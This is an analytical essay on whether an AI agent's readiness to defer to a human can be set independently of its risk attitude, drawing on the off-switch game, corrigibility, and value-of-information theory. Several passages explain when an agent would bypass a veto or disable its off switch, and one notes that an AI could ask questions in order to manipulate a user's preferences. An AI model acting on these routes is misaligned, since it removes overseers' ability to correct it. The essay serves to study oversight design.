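# Whether an AI agent's deferral of action can be set independently of its risk attitude

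## What does it mean to defer, and what is a risk attitude?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf with little supervision. Suppose an agent has found a hotel room for its user's trip next month. It can book the room now, or it can defer by messaging the user and waiting for a reply. An agent defers when it holds off acting, either to learn something first or to let a human decide. Its risk attitude is how it ranks a gamble against a sure outcome, which seems to be a separate matter. The question is whether a designer can set one without setting the other. For example, could two agents, one cautious with the user's money and one bold, be equally ready to ask before booking? Could a designer make the bold one ask more often without making it less bold?

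### Ways of not acting yet

The word "defer" covers several things. The simplest is learning first, in which the assistant gets more information before choosing from the same options. For example, it checks whether the conference has moved its dates, and then picks from the same rooms as before.

An assistant can instead cede the choice, which means that it proposes a booking, the user approves or vetoes it, and the assistant abides by her decision. The same message ("Shall I book this one?") can serve either purpose, so its wording does not reveal which kind of deferral is going on. If the user says no and the assistant still calculates that the room is right for her, an assistant that was only learning first may book it anyway, while one that has ceded the choice will not.

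In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define deference to cover decisions where the AI system believes it understands better than the human what is right. Their analogy is a doctor who is sure that a patient should have an anesthetic to help him sleep, but who is legally required to ask for his consent. She expects him to refuse, so his refusal gives her no new information, but she still has to respect it. Critch and Krueger connect deference to corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by its overseers, and argue that a system has to seek out corrections as well as tolerate them to stay corrigible over time. They also point out that stopping can be dangerous, as when a system stops steering a car or an aircraft with people on board, so humans usually want a shutdown to include a safe handoff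 of control.

A timing attitude is a preference about when uncertainty ends, even if knowing sooner is of no use. Say two hotels have waiting lists with the same price and odds. One announces its decision tonight and the other on Friday, and the user can't act on the news before Friday. An assistant that still prefers one list has a timing attitude.

Patience is separate from all of this because it requires no uncertainty. If a room costs $200 today and will certainly cost $150 next week, waiting for the lower price takes only patience. Psychologists and economists measure impatience as temporal discounting, the fall in a reward's subjective value as the delay grows. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists risk aversion and temporal discounting as separate traits among the 28 for which it has test items. It also lists ultracrepidarianism, the tendency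 to answer without the necessary information, which is close to a failure to learn first. The list has no trait for readiness to let a human decide, though conformity and agreeableness are close to it.

### Risk attitude

Two people can agree about the odds and about how good each outcome would be, and still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, while the mediocre one takes reservations. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books a table at the mediocre one. An AI planning their evenings would need to know their attitudes to risk as well as their tastes and the odds.

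The standard theory of choice under uncertainty scores an action by its expected utility. For each way the world might turn out, take its probability p and the utility u of what the action would bring about (a number for how good that result is), multiply the two, and add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ p(Sᵢ) × u(A in Sᵢ)

The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. If utility rises in a straight line with money, only the average payoff matters. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth $50 to the agent, and the agent is risk-neutral. If the utility curve flattens as money grows (a concave curve), the second $50 adds less utility than the first, and the agent will accept a sure amount below $50 in place of the gamble. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. The further this amount falls below the average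 payoff, the more risk-averse the agent is.

One concave curve recurs throughout this subject. Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, is the utility function

u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx)

in which a larger α means more risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is then −(1/α) × ln E[exp(−αX)], where E stands for the probability-weighted average. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, who train language models toward this rule, leave out the constant 1, which makes no difference to any choice. They work through the even chance of $100 or nothing with α = 0.01 per dollar. The value of exp(−αx) is about 0.368 if the agent wins and 1 if it does not. The average is 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 comes to about $38. Such an agent turns the gamble down for a sure $39 and keeps it when the alternative is a sure $37. Putting other values into the same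 formula gives about $49 for α = 0.001 and about $14 for α = 0.05.

Under CARA, adding $1,000 to both outcomes of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly $1,000, so the agent's existing wealth doesn't affect which gambles it takes. Changing α changes how the agent ranks gambles but not how it ranks sure amounts, because it prefers more money to less at every α. Changing α therefore changes only the agent's risk attitude.

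Clatterbuck and colleagues use the vocabulary a little differently. In their main text, an agent that maximizes expected utility is risk-neutral by definition, because they use utility to measure how good the outcomes are and treat risk attitude as a third factor alongside beliefs and utilities. An appendix sets out the concave-curve reading, which they do not favor. One reason they give involves a third diner, Tate, who is risk-neutral but dislikes the food at the fashionable restaurant. He and Kate may make the same bookings for unrelated reasons, and a single curve for each of them would hide this difference. The point is fair and also applies to AI systems, because anyone who wants to change only an agent's risk attitude first has to know which part of its behavior the risk attitude accounts for.

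An agent can also be risk-averse because of how it treats probabilities, even if its utility curve is straight. The best-known evidence is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't have both preferences, whatever utilities it assigns to these sums. The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), allows both because it can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability.

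Ambiguity aversion is a separate trait, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. An assistant might accept even odds of a good room when a thousand past guests support the estimate, but hesitate over a new hotel with no reviews. If it then asks its user about the new hotel, it does so because it doesn't know the odds, and α need not be involved.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured certainty equivalents by having nine language models choose between sure amounts and even-odds gambles worth ten tokens on average, either for themselves or on behalf of a human or another AI. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a human. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 9.10 and 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50 whoever the tokens were for, which is risk-neutral within the resolution of the test.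 The models had to pick one option or the other in this format, so their certainty equivalents do not show whether they would rather have asked. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5.5 as more extremely risk-averse and cite its very high rate of refusals. But a model that refuses to choose has not chosen the sure amount, and its refusal may well be a form of deferral.

### Two senses of "independent"

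Deferral is risk-invariant if it stays the same when only the risk attitude changes. It is separately adjustable if a designer can change it while the risk attitude stays fixed. An agent's deferral can have either property without the other, as the hotel assistant example shows.

Take some made-up figures. The assistant has found a room at a special rate and puts even odds on whether the user wants it. If she does, the booking leaves her $100 better off. If she does not, she pays $20 to cancel. She knows which it is, so asking her leads to $100 or nothing, the same gamble as before, less whatever charge the designer makes the assistant count for interrupting her. (Because the user is always right here, it does not matter whether the assistant treats her reply as information or as a verdict.) The CARA formula then gives these certainty equivalents, rounded to the dollar:

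| Charge for asking | Risk-neutral: book now | Risk-neutral: ask | α = 0.01: book now | α = 0.01: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | $50 | $23 | $38 |
| $5 | $40 | $45 | $23 | $33 |
| $12 | $40 | $38 | $23 | $26 |
| $20 | $40 | $30 | $23 | $18 |

Suppose an assistant's designer has permanently fixed the charge at zero, leaving α as the only setting. Asking does as well as booking if the user wants the room and $20 better if she does not, so the assistant asks at every value of α. Its deferral is risk-invariant but not separately adjustable, because the designer has no setting that would make it ask less. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a game with the same basic structure, in which a robot acts, does nothing, or proposes an action that a human may veto.

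A different assistant has a setting for the charge as well. At $12, it books the room if it is risk-neutral and asks if α is 0.01, so changing only its risk attitude changes whether it defers. But the designer can also make it ask by cutting the charge to $5 while keeping it risk-neutral. Its deferral is therefore separately adjustable but not risk-invariant. Changing the charge does change what the assistant is trying to achieve, but the definition requires only that α stay the same.

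An assistant has both properties if it must get approval for any purchase above a limit the designer sets, regardless of its α. It has neither if the charge is permanently fixed at $12 and α is again the only setting.

### Why a designer would want to set them apart

Users differ a good deal in their risk attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people made ten choices between a safer lottery (paying $2.00 or $1.60) and a riskier one (paying $3.85 or $0.10). In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rose from one in ten in the first choice to certainty in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery in the first four choices and then switches to the riskier one. Depending on the condition, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% risk-neutral and 6–15% risk-seeking.

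How an assistant should handle its user's risk attitude depends on what the assistant is for, and Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer has set or tightly limited, and the user picks from a menu, as savers pick between conservative and aggressive portfolios. They lean toward off-the-shelf tools, partly because risk attitudes are hard to measure. People's answers about hypothetical gambles poorly predict what they do, and different methods give different results for the same person. Under either model, though, a user who is willing to take risks ends up with an assistant that is willing to take them too.

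That same user may still want the assistant to ask before it does something irreversible. Someone who arrives at the airport an hour before an international flight, and is happy for her assistant to plan accordingly, might be appalled if it sold her car without asking. If the assistant asked questions only because it was cautious, matching its risk attitude to hers would stop it from asking. In the $12 row of the table, for example, the cautious assistant asks and the risk-neutral one goes ahead.

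The duty to ask may not depend on how willing the other person is to take risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues take an example from Buchak, who imagines driving a carpool with broken seat belts in the back. She would need everyone's permission to drive them in that car, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts, even if they would all have preferred the ride. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the safe choice is always exempt from needing permission, because a person who loses a chance at something good also has grounds for complaint. Their objection seems right for investments but less persuasive where the bad outcome is permanent.

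A proxy agent can also ask questions to learn the user's risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an assistant could tell the user that the outcome had a 20% chance and ask whether she still wants decisions like that one. They add that handing a choice to the human means little unless she has time to make it. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, it warned the human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before impact. An assistant that requests approval at the last second would likewise give its user too little time to decide.

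More deference is not always better. Critch and Krueger describe a powerful AI system that manages a city's electrical grid and defers to a single person on whether to shut it down. Many people could suffer or die as a result. A designer may therefore need to reduce deferral in some situations and increase it in others, which isn't possible with an assistant that asks at every level of risk aversion and has no other setting to change.

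## When will an AI defer whatever its risk attitude?

When asking was free, the hotel assistant asked its user at every value of α. That result doesn't depend on the figures or on the CARA formula. In a class of situations, an AI does at least as well by deferring as by doing anything else, whatever its risk attitude. Its deferral in these situations is risk-invariant, which is the sense of independence at issue here. The off-switch game is the standard model of such a situation.

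### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, set out the game in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot moves first and has three choices. It can carry out an action at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human and a shutdown is worth 0, which gives these payoffs:

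| Robot's choice | Human would let it go ahead | Human would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot tries to maximize the human's utility, but it doesn't know U, only a probability distribution over its possible values. The human may have tastes she can't fully write down, or she may know a fact that the robot doesn't. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the game models any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, so the "off switch" need not be a literal one.

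The main theorem assumes that the human vetoes exactly the harmful actions. She lets the robot go ahead if U is zero or more, and switches it off if U is negative. Let Δ be the expected utility of proposing minus the expected utility of the better of the other two choices. Then

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The left expression inside the brackets is the robot's gain from proposing instead of switching itself off. The right expression is its gain from proposing instead of acting, which is the harm that the human's veto prevents. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse on average. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, both gains are above zero and deferring is strictly best. *The Off-Switch Game* likens this to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

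*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that all values of U between −40 and 60 are equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she rejects it and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because asking avoids a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

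Rob still asks even when it is confident that Alice wants the hotel. Neth changes the range to between −10 and 90, which makes Rob 90% sure that she does. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

All of this gain comes from the match between Alice's veto and U. Suppose a faulty website blocked 40% of Rob's bookings at random. It would stop Rob as often as Alice does in the original example, but booking through it would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 that Rob gets by booking directly.

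### Why the risk attitude drops out

The theorem compares averages. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a version in which the robot estimates the human's utilities from her earlier choices, and their proof also compares averages. Deferring to a rational human yields the larger of two values, and by Jensen's inequality, the average of the larger value is at least as high as the larger of the two averages.

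This reasoning also applies to agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Applying an increasing function to U doesn't change which values are better than doing nothing, so the theorem still holds when the robot maximizes the expected value of the transformed U. The reasoning does not extend to agents that weight probabilities, as in Buchak's rule, or to agents that have no single probability distribution for computing an expected value.

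A simpler argument covers all of them. Instead of averaging, take the possible values of U one at a time:

| What the booking is worth to Alice | Rob books | Rob does nothing | Rob asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| −40 | −40 | 0 | 0 |

Asking yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. In every row, this is at least as good as booking and at least as good as doing nothing, so asking weakly dominates both. An agent respects dominance if it never ranks an option below another that is no better in any state of the world. Such an agent ranks asking at least as high as the alternatives, and can do so without knowing how likely each row is. A risk attitude matters when an agent has to accept a worse result in one state to get a better result in another, and Rob faces no such trade-off.

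The next table applies eight ways of evaluating gambles to Rob's choice. The figures are certainty equivalents, in the same units as U. They are new calculations and do not come from Russell or Neth.

| How the agent evaluates gambles | Book | Do nothing | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case only | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Risk-seeking (α = −0.05) | 27.7 | 0 | 28.8 |
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Risk-averse (α = 0.01) | 5.9 | 0 | 16.1 |
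| More risk-averse (α = 0.05) | −7.7 | 0 | 10.6 |
| REU, squaring the probabilities | −6.7 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Ambiguity-averse | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| Worst case only | −40 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a negative α in the certainty-equivalent formula is risk-seeking. The REU agent starts from the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. The ambiguity-averse agent doesn't know whether U is uniform between −40 and 60 or between −60 and 40, so it scores each option by the lower of the two averages.

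If these agents could only book or do nothing, the top four would book and the bottom four would do nothing. When they can also ask, none of them has a better option than asking. A designer in this situation could therefore match an assistant's risk attitude to its user's without making the assistant less willing to accept a veto.

### Has anyone made this argument before?

Economists have known the general result behind it for decades. In 1988, Peter Wakker showed that agents who violate the independence axiom, the part of expected utility theory most people break in Allais's choices, will sometimes turn down free information. Schlee (1991), in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, replied that they need never turn down perfect information, which removes all the relevant uncertainty. Schlee assumed that an agent cares about which prize it gets but not which gamble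 the prize came from. Under this assumption, the agent always finds perfect information at least as good as no information if and only if it respects dominance.

The proof is short. An agent that learns the state before choosing can pick the best option for that state, so no choice made in advance can do better in any state. An agent that violates dominance prefers some gamble B to a gamble A that is at least as good in every state. If it learns the state before choosing between them, it will take A's prize each time, so knowing the state amounts to getting A. If it has to choose in advance, it gets B, which it prefers, so it would rather not know the state.

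*The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory* (Schlee, 1990) had already found that, for agents that weight probabilities, perfect information never has negative value, though imperfect information may.

Rob learns from Alice's answer whether U is above or below zero, which is all it needs to know to choose between booking and doing nothing. This is not perfect information in the strict sense, because if she says yes, Rob still doesn't know whether the hotel is worth 5 or 60 to her.

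No published paper on AI seems to apply this reasoning to the off-switch game, and no referee has checked the application made here. Benavoli and colleagues discuss dominance in a different sense. They consider a human with several competing utilities and show that, if she is rational, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better for her on all of those utilities. The robot may still be unable to decide between deferring and an action that is better on some of them.

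Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* comes closer, although it argues that the original theorem depends on three strong assumptions about the AI: that it maximizes expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule (conditionalization), and has perfect access to the human's preferences. The dominance argument suggests that only the last is essential. An agent that cedes the choice doesn't need to update its beliefs correctly, because Alice's verdict takes effect whatever the agent later believes. Nor does it need to maximize expected utility, as long as it respects dominance.

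Neth also warns that agents following Buchak's rule may avoid information, and so fail to defer, because they put extra weight on the risk of misleading evidence. But Alice's answers in the original game are never misleading. In a footnote, Neth considers an agent for which Alice's verdict takes effect automatically, and gives misleading signals as the only reason it might refuse to defer, which fits the dominance argument well.

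### Ties

Dominance guarantees only that asking is at least as good as the alternatives. An agent that looks only at the worst case, for example, rules out booking because it could leave Alice 40 worse off. Asking and doing nothing both have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them and may never ask Alice anything. That makes it harmless but also useless. CARA agents are not exactly indifferent at any finite α, but they come close. At α = 1, asking is worth only 0.9, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

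The tie at the other extreme is more worrying. An agent that looks only at the best case values both asking and booking at 60, so it may well book without asking. A designer could fix this by adding a rule that the agent asks whenever it is indifferent, as long as the ties are exact.

Ties can also come from what the agent believes. If Rob is certain that Alice wants the hotel, booking and asking lead to the same result. If Rob can instead learn what she wants by some other means, such as reading her messages, then doing so before deciding would also yield max(U, 0), and he would have no reason to prefer either asking Alice or bypassing her. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions as an important limitation that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. It adds that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

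A designer could make the robot less certain, which strengthens its preference for deferring and leaves its risk attitude unchanged. This gives the designer some separate control over deferral, but it can make the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that level made it more inclined to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

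### What the argument needs

Asking dominates only if the agent values what the human values, the human knows U, asking doesn't itself lower the payoff, and the option is still available after the wait. If any of these conditions fails, asking will be worse than some alternative in at least one state, and the agent's risk attitude can then affect its choice.

Suppose the hotel pays a commission, which Rob counts as a benefit of 5. If the booking is worth −3 to Alice, she vetoes it, but Rob would have counted it as a gain of 2. In that state Rob does better by not asking. Averaged over all states, a risk-neutral Rob still prefers to ask, by 21 to 15, but its preference now depends on how likely each state is. An AI whose goals were further from Alice's would face more such states.

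Alice has to know whether U is positive, though not its exact value. Wängberg and colleagues treat it as true by definition that she knows this, since U is her own utility. It is less obvious that she knows it when U depends on facts she can't see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a partly collapsed shelf bracket that the human operator can't see from the floor. The operator might well approve a grasp that will bring the whole stack down.

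Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the hotel room sells out while Rob waits for an answer. A risk-neutral agent then books at once, because it values booking at 10 and asking at 9. An agent with α = 0.05 still asks, because it values asking at about 4.6 and booking at −7.7.

For an AI to defer whatever its risk attitude, its only alternatives to asking must also be taking the proposed action and doing nothing, as they are in the game. If Rob could also book a second hotel worth a certain 5 to Alice, asking about the expensive one would carry a risk, because a veto switches Rob off and leaves her with nothing. A risk-neutral agent would still ask, since the expected value of asking is 18. At α = 0.2, the certainty equivalent of asking is only about 4, so the agent would book the second hotel without consulting her.

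Asking the question must also leave U unchanged. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might alter Alice's preferences, and worries that an AI could have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. An AI that asks Alice questions in order to change her preferences in this way only appears to defer to her.

### A small charge for asking

Suppose every question costs Alice 2 units of annoyance. If the hotel is worth 60 to her, booking now gives 60 and asking gives 58. If it is worth −40, doing nothing gives 0 and asking gives −2. Asking no longer dominates either alternative, and agents with different risk attitudes part ways:

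| Agent | Book | Do nothing | Ask, at a charge of 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking (α = −0.05) | 27.7 | 0 | 26.8 | Books |
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 0 | 16 | Asks |
| Worst case only | −40 | 0 | −2 | Does nothing |

Deferral now depends on risk attitude, as it did with the $12 charge in the first hotel example. The charge here is only 2% of the range of U, but it makes the agents at the two extremes stop asking. A rule to ask when indifferent wouldn't help, since neither agent is indifferent any more.

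Benavoli and colleagues show that if communication carries any penalty, however small, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never defers to her, even if she is perfectly rational. They conclude that people who want to keep a working off switch should not penalize messages to the robot.

Tong's warehouse example also includes an explicit penalty for asking, set at 100. The robot knows that the grasp is hazardous, but not how much the operator minds dropped loads and blocked aisles. If she is the type of operator the robot has in mind, the grasp would cause her an average loss of 840. Provided that she treats a question as a warning and halts the grasp, asking is worthwhile when the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that she is that type. Tong derives this threshold from average payoffs, so it is right for a risk-neutral team, and a team with a different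 risk attitude would generally have a different threshold.

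## Does greater risk aversion make an agent more willing to wait for information?

Greater risk aversion does not always make an agent more willing to wait for information. In the hotel example, a charge of 2 per question was enough to make agents with different risk attitudes behave differently. More cautious agents there will pay more to find something out before acting, but only up to a certain level of caution. In some investment problems, the most cautious agents act first.

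### Free information

Alice's answer told Rob for certain whether the booking was good for her. Most information is less reliable. Suppose a booking is worth 60 to Alice with probability 0.6 and −40 with probability 0.4, and Rob can read a review of the hotel before deciding. The review has an 80% chance of being favorable if Alice would like the hotel and a 20% chance if she wouldn't. Reading the review does not dominate ignoring it, because a misleading review could lead Rob to reject a hotel that Alice would have liked.

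In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility still does at least as well on average by looking first, provided that looking is free. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a short proof. Call the agent's possible actions A, the possible states of the world K, and the possible pieces of evidence e. For each action and each piece of evidence, define

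g(A, e) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × P(e | Kᵢ) × u(A in Kᵢ)

This is the part of the action's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the agent would see e. An agent that chooses now has to take the same action in all of these cases, so it gets the largest total that any one action can offer. An agent that looks first can take the best action for each e and add up the results. A sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums:

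Σₑ max_A g(A, e) ≥ max_A Σₑ g(A, e)

The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. For a risk-neutral Rob, the values of g are as follows:

| | Favorable review | Unfavorable review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 25.6 | −5.6 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 25.6 | 0 | 25.6 |

Rob gets 20 by booking without the review and 25.6 by reading it first, so the review is worth 5.6 even though it is sometimes wrong.

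The proof works for any utility function. Changing α changes the numbers in the table but can't reverse the inequality, so for agents that maximize expected utility, free information never has negative value, whatever their level of risk aversion. Good's theorem covers unreliable information, which the dominance argument does not, but it applies to fewer kinds of agent. Agents that follow rules other than expected utility maximization, such as Buchak's, may turn down free information.

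Skyrms lists the proof's other assumptions. Gathering information must not change the facts or the available options. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a "compulsive loser" who understands the evidence and then picks the worst option. Neither has a reason to want information. Finally, the agent must not treat its own choice as evidence about the state of the world.

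Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to experiences that shift an agent's probabilities without making it certain of anything, such as a glimpse of an object in poor light.

### What an agent will pay to ask

Good's theorem shows that free information never has negative value, but it doesn't give the size of that value, which matters when asking costs something. Suppose Rob can ask Alice, who always knows whether she wants the hotel. Under CARA, a charge for asking lowers the certainty equivalent of asking by exactly the amount of the charge. The most Rob will pay to ask is therefore the certainty equivalent of asking for free minus that of the best alternative to asking. The figures below, like the other worked examples in this section, are new calculations.

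| α | Book without asking | Ask for free | Most Rob would pay to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 31.6 | 23.9 |
| 0.0167 | 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 0.05 | −21.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 0.1 | −30.8 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The last column rises and then falls, peaking at the value of α where Rob stops being willing to book uninformed. The trend reverses there because Rob's alternative to asking changes from booking uninformed to not booking at all.

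Below the peak, Rob would otherwise book, so asking works like insurance. Rob pays the charge in every case and avoids a loss of 40 if Alice doesn't want the room. A more risk-averse agent will therefore pay more to ask.

Above the peak, Rob would do nothing if it didn't ask, and would get 0 for certain. Asking is now the risky choice, because Rob is certain to pay the charge but has only a 60% chance of gaining 60. The more risk-averse Rob is, the less it will pay for that chance.

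*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* (*Decision Analysis*, 2013) gives a general version of this result for two investors who can accept or reject an uncertain investment. If both would accept it without information, the more risk-averse investor values perfect information more. If both would reject it, the more risk-averse investor values information less, whether it is perfect or partial. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (*Operations Research*, 1985) covers a class of projects that lose money or break even on average. A risk-neutral investor will pay at least as much for perfect information about such a project as a risk-averse one. For example, if there were only a 30% chance that Alice wanted the hotel, booking would lose 10 on average. A risk-neutral Rob would then pay up to 18 to ask her, compared with 14.5 at α = 0.01 and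 6.7 at α = 0.05.

Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2017), in *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases*, give a simple argument for cases where no investment is worth making without information. Suppose a cautious investor buys some information and then invests according to what she learns. The price and the investments together are a gamble that she prefers to keeping her money. A less risk-averse investor would also accept this gamble, and might do even better by investing differently, so he buys the information too.

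They also find that halving the price of information makes it attractive to investors who are twice as risk-averse as before. This depends on investors being able to choose how much to invest. An investor with half the α places bets twice as large, so the information is worth twice as much to her. Rob can't book half a hotel room, so the rule holds only roughly for Rob. At a charge of 20, Rob stops asking once α passes about 0.039. At a charge of 10, the limit is about 0.091, somewhat more than double.

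### What Rob does instead of asking

An agent that doesn't ask may book or do nothing, and the difference matters for safety. At a charge of 20, Rob books without asking Alice only when it is closest to risk-neutral, with α below about 0.005. It asks when α is between 0.005 and 0.039, and does nothing above that. Raising α beyond 0.039 therefore stops Rob from asking, but doesn't make it book without asking.

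So deferral depends on risk attitude here, but it can stay the same over a limited range. If the charge is below 9.1, Rob asks at every value of α from 0 to 0.1. If the charge is 30, Rob never asks, and α only determines whether it books or does nothing.

The result also depends on how the designer applies the charge. So far the charge has reduced the payoff before the utility function is applied, but a designer might instead subtract it from the utility itself. With the CARA utility function, asking raises Rob's expected utility by about 0.20 at α = 0.01, 0.57 at α = 0.05 and 0.60 at α = 0.1. A fixed penalty of 0.5 would therefore stop Rob from asking at α = 0.01 but not at the two higher values, so the fall in the table disappears.

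Utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten leaves its choices between gambles unchanged but makes a fixed utility penalty matter only a tenth as much. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, measures the value of information in utility and finds that a CARA agent values information more when it is poorer. The amount of money the agent would pay for information, however, does not depend on its wealth. Comparing how often agents with different values of α ask for help therefore requires knowing whether they face a utility penalty or a monetary charge for asking.

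### Partial information

Greater risk aversion can make an agent act without waiting for information if that information is incomplete. *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* shows that, for investors who would accept an investment uninformed, greater risk aversion may no longer raise the value of information when the information only narrows down the possible outcomes.

A small change to the hotel example shows how. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the booking is worth 60 to Alice, a 30% chance that the dates of her conference have changed and she loses 10 on a rebooking fee, and a 10% chance that she will hate the hotel and lose 40. Rob can check the dates, but this won't reveal whether she will hate the hotel.

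| α | Most Rob would pay to check the dates | Choice at a charge of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.0 | Books without checking |
| 0.025 | 4.6 | Checks |
| 0.035 | 4.3 | Books without checking |

A very cautious Rob worries most about the loss of 40. Checking the dates can't prevent that loss, and paying for the check raises it to 44.4. At α = 0.035, this increase outweighs the benefit of avoiding the smaller loss, so Rob goes ahead without checking. The effect is small here and occurs only for a narrow range of charges, but it shows that a very cautious agent can act without checking. The previous example was more reassuring because agents above the peak either asked or did nothing.

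Whitmeyer asks whether a change in risk aversion could make an agent value every kind of information more, whatever the agent believes beforehand. Outside of finely balanced special cases, neither an increase nor a decrease in risk aversion does this.

Information is only worth something if it might change what the agent does. A risk-neutral Rob, choosing between a gain of 60 and a loss of 40, books when the chance that Alice wants the hotel is above 40%. A risk-averse Rob with α = 0.05 needs a chance of at least 87%. A favorable review raises the chance from 60% to about 86%, which is still slightly too low for the risk-averse Rob to book, so the review is worthless to that Rob and worth 5.6 to the risk-neutral one. If Rob had started out 90% sure, a clue that might have lowered the chance to 80% would have been useful only to the risk-averse agent. Each agent values information most when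 its beliefs are close to its threshold, and changing α moves the threshold.

### Waiting to make an irreversible investment

Economists have studied a similar question about investments that can't be undone. A company that has not yet built a factory can build it later or drop the plan if the market worsens. Building the factory gives up this option. In the standard "real options" theory, the company therefore waits until the project is worth more than it costs by a sufficient margin. The margin is larger when the project's value fluctuates more, because waiting lets the company avoid bad outcomes while keeping the chance of good ones.

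The investor's attitude to risk plays no role in the standard theory, which assumes that she either is risk-neutral or can offset all of the project's risk by trading other assets. If she can offset all the risk, the best time to invest is the same whatever her attitude to risk. Miao and Wang (2007), in *Investment, Consumption, and Hedging under Incomplete Markets*, point out that these assumptions often fail for entrepreneurs, who may be unable to sell or insure their projects.

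Suppose a property developer can put up a building for 100. He could build now and sell at today's price of 110, for a certain profit of 10. Or he could wait a year, when the price will be either 140 or 80 with equal probability. He would then build only if the price was 140, so his profit would be either 40 or 0.

Another developer faces the same prices but plans to keep the building. If she builds now, she will still own it when the price changes, so she ends up with a gain of 40 or a loss of 20. Her average gain from building now is also 10. If she waits, she faces the same prospects as he does. The table gives the most that each of them would pay in order to wait:

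| α | Developer who will sell | Developer who will keep the building |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| 0.02 | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 11.3 |
| 0.1 | Builds now even if waiting is free | 6.7 |

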